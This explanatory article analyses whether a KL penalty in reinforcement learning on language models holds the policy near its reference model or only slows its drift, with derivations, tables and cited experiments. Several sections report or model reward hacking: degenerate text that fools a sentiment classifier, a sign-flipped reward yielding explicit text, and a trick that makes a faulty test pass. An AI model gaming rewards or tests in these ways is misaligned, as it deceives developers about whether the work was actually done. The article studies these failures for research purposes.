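# Does a KL penalty hold a model near its base model or only slow its departure?

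## What the penalty is and what is in dispute

A KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model moves away from a reference, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that the penalty uses. The penalty is common, but its effect over a long training run is disputed. With the penalty, the model may settle at a limited distance from the reference, or it may keep moving away for as long as training continues, only more slowly.

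### The objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy, written π, is the language model, and an action is a complete response. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt drawn from a dataset, the entire response receives one score, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

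The score can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. They then trained a network to score continuations so that the chosen one tended to score highest. These scores are estimates and have no built-in ceiling. A verifiable reward comes instead from an automatic check, in which a program runs a unit test or compares the final answer with a known one, and usually returns 1 or 0.

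With either kind of score r, and with π0 for the reference policy, training with the penalty tries to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving away. In practice the algorithm subtracts β·log(π/π0) from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of these deductions is the penalty.

### KL divergence in numbers

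KL(π‖π0) is the average of log(π/π0) over responses drawn from the policy π, where π0 is the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy is e (about 2.72) times as likely as the reference to produce a response, that response has a log-ratio of one nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 for each. Then KL = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, the objective is as follows.

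| Probability of B under the policy | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the reference) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

At β = 1 the best policy produces B about 23 per cent of the time, and producing it more often would raise the penalty by more than the reward. At β = 0.1 the best policy produces B more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the penalty has almost no effect on which policy is best.

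The measure rises much more when a policy takes up a response that the reference rarely produces than when it drops such a response. A policy that gives up B altogether is only 0.11 nats from the reference, while one that gives up A is 2.30 nats away. Lambert describes the same property in full-sized models, where the large penalties fall on text to which the reference gives low probability.

Log-ratios add up over the many tokens of a real response. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move 10 nats from the reference on 24-token continuations. A policy would be 10 nats away if it sampled like the reference but kept only a favoured set of responses, which together make up about 1 in 22,000 of the reference's samples. By that measure 10 nats is far, but the continuations still read as ordinary English.

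### Why developers added it

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to write positive continuations of passages from novels, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The model continued every passage with the same string, part of which ran "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this output 99.97 per cent positive on average. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses, only produced different gibberish. Evidently variety alone was not enough, and coherent text depended on the comparison with a model of real language. People judged the style in these tasks, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of how the tasks were defined.

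Their other main reason is that the reward model was trained on responses from the starting model, so its scores are most trustworthy on similar text. As the policy moves away, its responses look less like what the reward model was trained on, and a high score may be a mistake. The penalty keeps the policy in the range where the scores are reliable. This reason applies less to verifiable rewards, since a unit test does not become less accurate when the code is unusual, although a policy can still find incorrect answers that pass a badly written test.

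If the reward model's scores are valid only within some distance of the reference model, the policy has to stay within that distance for the whole run. A penalty that only slows the policy's departure is therefore enough only if the developer stops training early.

### Where it came from

In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the mathematics of the KL penalty to control theory, where Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen were working with costs of this form in the mid-2000s. He says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

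In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended the penalty to sequence-generating networks. They had trained a network on existing music to compose melodies and wanted to correct its habits with rules from music theory, but they did not trust the rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for diverging from it. This let the rules adjust the music while the penalty preserved what the network had learned from data.

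Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the same approach to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They rewarded a dialogue model for asking questions and for signs that people were enjoying the conversation. Without the penalty, the model asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token maximum with phrases that made little sense. With the penalty, its sentences stayed plausible and it became more cheerful and polite.

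Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they set a target KL value and let β vary. The target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. An automatic rule raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 per cent per update. In their summarisation tasks they kept β constant, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

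When a controller adjusts the penalty coefficient β to hold KL at 10 nats, a flat KL curve shows that the controller works, but not where the policy would have settled with a fixed β. The changes in β are more informative. If β levels off, the policy has probably found a balance at that distance. If β has to keep rising, something is still pushing the policy away from the base model.

### The step limit in PPO is a different thing

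Ziegler and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO has its own safeguard against moving too far, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty.

PPO collects a batch of actions from the current policy and makes several optimisation passes over it. For each action, it tracks the ratio of the probability under the policy being updated to the probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO clips this ratio so that, under the PPO paper's preferred setting, the objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1.2 for an action that did better than expected, or falls below 0.8 for one that did worse. The updated policy then collects the next batch and becomes the new point of comparison.

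The clip limits how much each update changes the policy, but not the total change over many updates. Schulman and colleagues give an example from a simulated hopping robot in which one update moved the policy by a KL of about 0.02. A thousand such updates could take a policy far from where it started, because the clip compares each new policy only with the one just before the update. The penalty against π0 compares the policy with the same model at every update.

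Shared terms add to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that replaces the clip with a KL penalty, whose coefficient they also called β. That penalty compares the policy with its own recent copy, and it takes the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the older policy's actions. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show that a KL term between successive policies, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample, exactly reproduces the clip's gradient. Neither the penalty nor the clip ties the policy to its starting point. Jaques and colleagues had already explained the difference in *Sequence Tutor*. A method that penalises distance from the previous iteration's policy still solves the original reward problem, only in cautious steps, whereas a fixed reference changes the problem.

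Many runs use both devices at once, and intermediate designs are possible. Lambert notes that the reference is most often a static model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning training. If a team replaces its reference periodically, the penalty limits drift from each reference only until the next replacement. The more often the team replaces it, the closer the penalty comes to a limit on step size.

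### Two readings of a run that continues

On the bounded-tilt reading, the objective has one best policy, and training moves the model towards it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) set out this view in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising the distance to a fixed target distribution, which is the reference with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. The target depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the number of training steps. As training continues, KL should therefore rise and then level off, at a higher value when β is smaller. Doubling the length of the run after that point should change very little.

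On the slowed-drift reading, the penalty slows the policy's movement away from the base model but doesn't stop it. Each update can still increase the reward by more than it increases the penalty, so KL keeps growing with training and never levels off, though it grows more slowly when β is larger. How far the policy has moved therefore depends mainly on when the run ended.

Comparing runs with and without the penalty cannot show whether it holds the model near its base or only slows its departure. In the chatbot experiments of 2019, Jaques and colleagues report that the unpenalised models diverged from the original "quickly and continuously", and that KL was lower with the penalty throughout training. Either reading predicts lower KL. The readings differ on whether KL levels off or keeps rising late in a long run with a fixed β and a fixed reference, but even that evidence can mislead. The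 curve may flatten because the learning rate has fallen to nearly nothing, or still be climbing because the optimum is far away and training is slow.

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that have separate answers.

**Does an optimum exist?** Dymetman proves that there is exactly one best policy whenever the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses is finite. Any reward with an upper limit meets this condition, such as a check that returns 0 or 1. The condition also holds whenever the set of possible responses is finite, as it is when their length is capped. An optimum therefore usually exists in practice, but the theorem does not usefully limit how far it can be from the reference. In the two-response example above, the optimum at β = 0.1 gave very little probability to the reference's usual response.

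**Does training reach the best policy?** A proof that a best policy exists does not show that gradient updates find it, or that a network of a given size can represent it. Seeds trained with the same β ended at different KL values, and since a single optimum has a single KL, those runs cannot all have reached it. There is also evidence that training can come close. Ziegler and colleagues compared a small model, trained on the sentiment classifier's reward, with an estimate of the best reward attainable at the same KL. After two million sampled continuations, the length of their main experiments, the model was well short of the estimate, but more training closed most of the gap. They could make the estimate only at modest KL values, because higher values would have required too many samples.

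The optimum is best only as judged by the reward r, which may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues distinguish specifying the wrong target from failing to approximate the right one. Later experiments measure how often a policy's true quality falls while its reward keeps rising, but Ziegler and colleagues had already reported a clear case of a wrong target in 2019. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward in one of their runs, while training continued to pull the model towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, fluently and even in response to the most innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

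## The exact optimum and its Bayesian reading

The penalised objective has a best policy with an exact formula. For a fixed prompt, let y be a response and r(y) its reward. The best policy is

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This tilted optimum is the reweighted reference of the bounded-tilt reading, and a smaller β makes the tilt steeper.

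### Deriving the formula

The proof needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that takes only a few lines. Start with the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z

Now put this expression into the objective, E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0), where both averages run over responses from the policy π. The reward term contributes β·log Z plus β times the average of log(π*/π0). The penalty subtracts β times the average of log(π/π0). The π0 terms cancel, which leaves

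E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β·log Z. The argument requires Z to be finite, which it isn't for some heavy-tailed rewards.

The earlier example with two responses is a quick check. The reference gave the rewarded response B a probability of 0.1. At β = 1, Z = 0.9 + 0.1·e = 1.172, so π* produces B with probability 0.272/1.172, or 23 per cent, and the best score is log 1.172 = 0.16. Both figures match the table.

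The identity also shows that any other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) below the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by penalised return. At a fixed β, ranking policies by that return is the same as ranking them by their distance from π*. But the shortfall shrinks with β. A policy 5 nats from the optimum loses 5 units of reward at β = 1 and only 0.05 at β = 0.01, so closing the gap improves the return very little when the penalty is weak.

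Long before anyone trained a language model, physicists knew this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. The Gibbs variational principle is the result that this distribution maximises this kind of objective. Dymetman's note on exponential families credits the control theorists Todorov and Kappen, as well as Brian Ziebart, who in 2010 derived the special case in which the reference gives every action equal probability. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls the solution classical and lists several reinforcement learning methods from 2010 onwards that use it.

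### The reference as a prior

Most discussions of the penalty now start from Korbak, Perez and Buckley's interpretation of the formula. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the belief were true, then rescaling. The formula for π* has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues treat the reference π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

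To make this more than a resemblance, they introduce an imaginary yes-or-no event, "optimality", which a response y triggers with probability exp(r(y)). They assume that rewards are never positive, because a probability cannot exceed one, and they set β to 1. Neither assumption is very restrictive if the reward has an upper limit. Subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not π*, and dividing the rewards by β in advance has the same effect as using β in the formula.

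Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability. A text with a 90 per cent chance of being inoffensive keeps 90 per cent of its original weight, and one with a 1 per cent chance keeps 1 per cent. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Nobody can compute this posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Statisticians often handle such cases with variational inference, in which they choose a tractable family of distributions and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent. The objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), so maximising it is the same as minimising this divergence. Korbak and colleagues also reach this result by showing that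 the objective (at β = 1) is a lower bound on the log-probability of the optimality event.

On this reading, the evidence enters penalised training once, through r and β. Further training adds no evidence, so the target stays the same however long the run. A Bayesian who sees a hundred observations, by contrast, updates a hundred times and may end up far from the prior.

The posterior π* is also defined independently of training, so one can try to sample from it while leaving the language model frozen. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this by running several copies of an agent in parallel, using a small trained network to estimate how well each is likely to do, and periodically dropping the weak runs and duplicating the strong ones. If the estimates are right, the sample approaches π* as the number of copies grows. In simulated online shopping, science and crafting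 tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough copies it also beat Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt. These results are weak evidence about π*, because an agent that only has to finish the task can keep the single best run, which is no longer a draw from the posterior.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

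Korbak and colleagues say that their reading explains why penalised models stay fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, any split between them is equally good, including giving everything to one. This holds even if the model explores perfectly and the reward captures human preferences exactly. The blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of an earlier experiment that rewarded a text with 1 if it contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Countless sentences with a single mention would have earned the full reward, but the model settled into a narrow set of texts that repeated the word as often as possible.

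The penalised optimum π*, by contrast, gives responses with equal rewards equal multipliers, so it keeps them in the reference's proportions. With the Paris reward, π* produces the reference's variety of sentences about Paris, plus some sentences that don't mention Paris. Dymetman proves a general version for 0/1 rewards. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference conditioned on success. This is the closest policy to the reference among those that always succeed.

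Korbak and colleagues also argue from experience. Reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise the divergence from a target distribution, without using reinforcement learning, give results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental.

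At the optimum, a model can still collapse in practice and give one response nearly always, because the probability of every other response can be negligible, as in the two-response example at β = 0.1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula to conclude that the model cannot collapse, but its proof shows only that the optimum gives every action a non-zero probability.

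Small differences in reward are enough to cause this. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The optimum produces the better one 2.7 times as often at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01. When rewards are exactly equal, the optimum keeps the reference's relative probabilities, but these may already be very uneven. If the reference produces one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does π*, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself therefore causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They blame the common use of a weak penalty and verifiable rewards that score all correct answers equally. Their remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the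 target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region.

Dymetman describes another kind of collapse, which can arise when the network cannot represent π*. Training can then reach only imperfect approximations, and a small β favours success over variety among them. In his toy example, three of five possible outputs are correct, and the reference conditioned on success would produce these three 20, 44 and 36 per cent of the time. One candidate policy nearly matches these proportions but is correct only 93 per cent of the time. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives 88 per cent of its probability to a single output. The second candidate scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, even though lowering β moves π* itself closer to the conditioned reference.

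Experiments show both the penalty's protection and its limits. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity falls continuously without the penalty. If the base model is already capable, the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, fell whether models were trained with the usual KL penalty or with none.

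*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the clearest evidence of what the penalty preserves. On the PantryPlan planning task, the initial model scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure. After training with β = 0.3, it scored 0.93, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 83 per cent of the time. On a mathematical task, the same β left this success rate at 21 per cent, against 82 per cent for a method that instead rehearsed correct solutions found during training. Both results fit the formula, in which a strong penalty preserves the reference model's failures as well as its variety.

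Some readers of Korbak's post questioned whether a model should stay near the reference at all. One commenter wrote that it "feels like more of a hack to me" and argued that developers who want ten varied answers should reward variety, since there is no reason to think web text has the right amount. Another replied that human feedback may never become good enough to optimise fully, in which case staying close to existing data protects against exploiting mistakes in the feedback.

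The first commenter did think the penalty could make the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. Slowed drift would be enough for that, as long as developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. The reply's argument depends on bounded tilt, because it assumes that the feedback stays flawed however long training lasts.

### What kind of evidence a reward is

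In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence is something that happened, and a model of the world determines how probable it was. Here, a developer chooses both the reward and β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and π* a generalised posterior. The mathematics is the same, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the update has the right size or direction.

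The direction is the harder of the two to check. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider rewarding a model that predicts camera images. If the reward is 1 when a cat is in the frame, the posterior is the model's predictions given a cat. If people reward images for being beautiful, the model may learn to predict a more beautiful world, or only whatever pleases these raters. Both earn the reward, and the formula doesn't determine which one a network will generalise to. They suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which would at least give exp(r) a definite meaning.

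The size of the update depends on β. When the reward is a log-probability, dividing it by β raises the probability to the power 1/β. At β = 1 a rater's judgment counts once, and at β = 0.02 it counts as if fifty independent raters had all agreed on it. A text that one rater thinks 90 per cent likely to be acceptable then keeps 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a per cent, of its weight. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post suspected that penalties in practice are about this weak, so that training resembles an update on a dataset containing each example fifty times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

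They also concede that they cannot explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout real training runs, as Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022. The formula for π* does yield a square root in a simple case. If rewards under the reference follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting shifts the whole curve upwards by σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is σ·√(2·KL).

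But this compares the end points of different runs, each with its own β, whereas Bai and colleagues observed the relation within a single run. The two results would agree if the model passed close to the optimum for a large β during training, then the optimum for a smaller one, and so on. The Bayesian reading can't establish whether this happens, because it describes only the optimum for a given β.

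### How far the optimum can be

For bounded rewards, the formula puts a limit on every response at once. Suppose all rewards lie between a and b. By the definition of π*,

log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it lies between exp(a/β) and exp(b/β), and log Z lies between a/β and b/β. The term r(y)/β lies in the same range. Two numbers in a range of width (b − a)/β cannot differ by more than that width, and so

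|log(π*(y)/π0(y))| ≤ (b − a)/β

This inequality justifies the name bounded tilt. No response can become more than exp((b − a)/β) times as likely as it was under the reference, or less likely by more than the same factor. The KL divergence of π* from the reference is the average log of this likelihood ratio under π*, so it is at most (b − a)/β. Neither limit depends on the model's size, the reward's quality or the length of the run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend bounded rewards to limit the update when nobody can say exactly what the reward means.

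The limit on how far the optimum can move from the base model depends only on the ratio of the reward's range to β. Rewards from 0 to 10 with β = 1 give the same optimum as the same rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores have no built-in ceiling, there is no usable limit unless the developer clips them.

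For a reward between 0 and 1, the limit at β = 1 is a factor of 2.7, which is a real restraint. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at β = 0.04 about 72 billion. At β = 0.001, the smallest value in the experiments on PantryPlan and the mathematical task, the factor has 435 digits.

### A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion

Whether factors of this size matter depends on how rare the unwanted behaviour was initially. With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of reward by exactly exp(1/β). Suppose that on some prompt only one behaviour earns a reward of 1, such as a trick that makes a faulty test pass, and that the reference model does this once in a billion responses.

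| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the behaviour under π* | KL(π*‖π0) in nats | Upper limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0000003% | almost 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 33% | 6.1 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% | 20.4 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 300 trillion | 99.9997% | 20.7 | 33.3 |

The best policy almost never uses the trick at β = 0.1 but almost always uses it at β = 0.04. Both values look like ordinary small penalties and satisfy the proven bound.

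The change is abrupt because the formula sets a fixed gain in reward against a fixed KL divergence multiplied by β. Always producing a behaviour that the reference produces once in a billion times gives a divergence of log(1,000,000,000) = 20.7 nats. The gain is 1 unit of reward, so it equals the penalty when β·20.7 = 1, at β = 0.048. As β falls from 0.062 to 0.0395, the behaviour's share of the optimum's responses rises from 1 to 99 per cent. The balance point falls only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. A behaviour a thousand times rarer, at one in a trillion, still makes up over half of the optimum's responses once β is below 0.036.

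A probability of one in a billion isn't extreme for text. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a language model usually gives every sequence a nonzero probability, though it can be astronomically small. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has an overall probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A behaviour such as the trick above covers many responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs, so it can be far more likely than any one of them.

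The example depends on the trick being the only thing that earns the reward. If the reference also solves the problem honestly 30 per cent of the time, honest solutions get the same multiplier as the trick, and the optimum keeps the two in their original ratio of 300 million to 1. However small β becomes, the trick's share of the optimum never rises above about 3.3 in a billion. But if the model has no common way to succeed, or the reward scores the trick higher than honest work, the optimum can consist almost entirely of something the reference practically never does. Training might still not find the trick, because a run might never sample a response that rare.

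### Penalties averaged over tokens

These calculations assume that the penalty uses the log-ratio summed over all tokens in the response. If an implementation uses the average per token instead, it divides the penalty by the number of tokens. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.1 then acts like 0.0001, and the limit on the summed log-ratio rises from 10 nats to 10,000.

Some implementations divide the whole loss, including the reward term, by the response's length. If all responses are the same length, this doesn't change the optimum, and β keeps its meaning. If lengths vary, tokens in long responses get less weight than tokens in short ones, so the run no longer optimises exactly the objective that π* maximises. Two teams that report the same β may therefore have trained towards quite different optima.

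## Whether training reaches the optimum and stays there

The formula for the tilted optimum π* gives the end point of a penalised run, but not the route or the time it takes. In one idealised case, the route and timing also have an exact formula. Real training differs from this case in several ways, some of which change the end point.

### An idealised run

We assume that training can change the probability of every response independently and that it follows the natural gradient. A natural gradient step moves in the direction that raises the objective fastest for a given change in the model's output distribution, whereas an ordinary gradient step does so for a given change in its weights. The natural gradient therefore doesn't depend on how the network stores the distribution. We also ignore sampling noise and measure the amount of training so far by t, the number of steps times the learning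 rate.

Without a penalty, the natural gradient raises the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its reward, minus a common amount that keeps the probabilities summing to one. After training for time t, the policy is proportional to

π0(y) · exp(t·r(y))

This is the formula for π* with t in place of 1/β.

The penalty changes the effective reward of a response from r(y) to r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)). Suppose the policy has reached some point on the unpenalised path, where it is proportional to π0·exp(s·r). At that point log(π/π0) equals s·r(y) minus a constant, so the effective reward is (1 − βs)·r(y) plus a constant. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect. The penalty therefore pulls in exactly the opposite direction to the reward's push, and the policy stays on the same path but moves along it more slowly:

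ds/dt = 1 − βs, and so s = (1 − exp(−βt))/β

When rewards are 0 or 1, s is how much training has raised the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Without a penalty, the log-odds rise by t.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the reference model produces a trick once in a billion responses and only that trick earns the reward.

| Training time t | Rise in log-odds, no penalty | Rise in log-odds, β = 0.04 | Probability of the trick, no penalty | Probability of the trick, β = 0.04 |
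|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.000015% | 0.000009% |
| 25 | 25 | 15.8 | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 50 | 21.6 | almost 100% | 71% |
| 100 | 100 | 24.5 | almost 100% | 97.9% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 25 | 100% | 98.6% |

At t = 5 the penalty has made very little difference. At t = 100 the log-odds have almost stopped changing in the penalised run but are still rising at full speed in the unpenalised run.

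### The penalty as early stopping

In this idealised case, the penalty is exactly equivalent to early stopping. The penalised run passes through the same policies as the unpenalised run, in the same order, and ends at the policy the unpenalised run reaches at t = 1/β. With β = 0.04, a developer could drop the penalty, stop training at t = 25 and get the same model as from a penalised run of unlimited length.

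This run is well described as slowed drift at the start and bounded tilt at the end, and the product βt determines which one an observer sees. When βt is 0.1, the penalised policy has gone 95 per cent as far along the path as the unpenalised one, and by the time βt is 3, it has gone 95 per cent of the way to its own end point. With β = 0.001, βt reaches 3 only at t = 3,000, and most experiments would end long before then.

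It's hard to measure t in a real run, but the rise in log-odds, s, is enough to work out how strongly the penalty is acting. The speed is 1 − βs, so βs is the fraction of the reward's push that the penalty cancels. If training has raised the log-odds of success by 5 and β is 0.001, the penalty is cancelling 0.5% of the push. Such a run provides almost no evidence about where the penalty would eventually stop it.

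The KL divergence is a less reliable guide when rewards are 0 or 1, because a flat KL curve then doesn't show that the penalty has stopped the run. If the reference succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, as in the two-response example, a policy that always succeeds and keeps the reference's mix of successful answers is only 2.30 nats away. In the idealised case, KL levels off at this value even without a penalty, because there is no more reward to gain.

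At common values of β, the penalty hardly affects the final success rate on prompts of ordinary difficulty. If the reference succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an idealised run with β = 0.04 passes 99 per cent at t = 6.1, compared with 5.4 without a penalty. Dymetman suggests replacing β with the success rate it implies, which is easier to interpret. A run starting from 30 per cent would settle at 95 per cent if β were about 0.26.

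The idealised run may also explain the square-root relation between reward and KL that Bai and colleagues observed within single runs. For bell-curve rewards, the formula for π* gives this relation only between the end points of runs with different β. In the idealised run, each policy along the path is the optimum for some larger β, so the relation also holds within a single run. This is only a possible explanation, because Bai and colleagues trained large networks with PPO, which only roughly resembles the idealised process. Under that process, runs with and without the penalty should also follow the same curve of quality against KL, a comparison that Gao and colleagues made in 2022.

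Most parts of this derivation have already been published. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under the natural gradient the penalty alone shrinks a displacement in log-odds at a rate of β. Adding a constant push from the reward gives the formula above. For a broader class of reinforcement learning problems, *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) proves that regularised training converges exponentially to its optimum, at any rate below the regularisation strength. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) also concludes that stronger regularisation speeds convergence, but to the regularised optimum. A strong penalty therefore makes a run settle sooner and closer to the reference.

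*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses a guarantee for training with the regularisation strength set to 1/t, the same relation between penalty and training time as here. Its reference policy is uniform.

*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a different penalty, on the squared length of the path training has followed, is exactly equivalent to early stopping. That penalty never changes the direction of training and stops the run at a finite time. A KL penalty stops the run only in the limit and leaves the direction unchanged only under special conditions, such as those assumed above.

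### When the checker makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues ask whether errors in an automatic checker only slow learning or also change its outcome. They group responses by the method of solution, treat each method as one option in a single choice, and follow the share of wrong answers, p. Their measure of the checker's quality is J, the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has J = 1, one that guesses has J = 0, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative J. For GRPO without a penalty they derive

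dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]² · C

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. C is a positive number, at most 2, that is higher when the model relies on only a few methods. Since every other factor is positive, the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0. If J is negative, however slightly, the share rises towards 1.

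They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly reversing some of the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. After training with a perfect checker it solved 20.8 per cent, and at J = 0 it solved 13.4 per cent. At J = −0.1, where the checker accepted 60 per cent of wrong answers and 50 per cent of correct ones, it solved only 0.16 per cent.

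The penalty adds another term to the equation:

−β · p(1 − p) · (ℓ − ℓ0)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of a wrong answer under the policy, and ℓ0 is the log-odds under the reference. As p approaches 0 or 1, the difference ℓ − ℓ0 grows without limit while the reward's effect fades, so the run can no longer end at either extreme. Rad and colleagues conclude that it settles at a single stable point in between. This point is below the reference's share of wrong answers if the checker is useful and above it if the checker is misleading.

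With a misleading checker and a small β, the run still ends with almost all answers wrong. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the share of correct answers at the balance point shrinks almost in proportion to β. They therefore recommend the penalty for stability but not as a substitute for a good checker.

The formula for π* gives an even worse result, so a stable end point does not help much here. A correct answer earns J more reward than a wrong one on average, so π* raises the log-odds of a correct answer by J/β. If the reference is right half the time and J = −0.1, the optimum is right 7.6 per cent of the time at β = 0.04 and 0.005 per cent at β = 0.01.

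The penalty also changes the effect of a checker that is useful but unreliable. Rad and colleagues argue that without a penalty, such a checker only slows training, because every positive J eventually leads to the same result. With a penalty, the checker's reliability also affects where training ends. At β = 0.04, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by at most 25 with a perfect checker, but by at most 7.5 when J = 0.3.

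Rad and colleagues ran all their experiments with β = 0, so they did not test the predicted balance point. Another problem is that their equation uses the ordinary gradient for the reward and the natural gradient for the penalty, which gives the reward term an extra factor of p(1 − p). As a result, the balance point, unlike π*, depends on the learning rate and on C.

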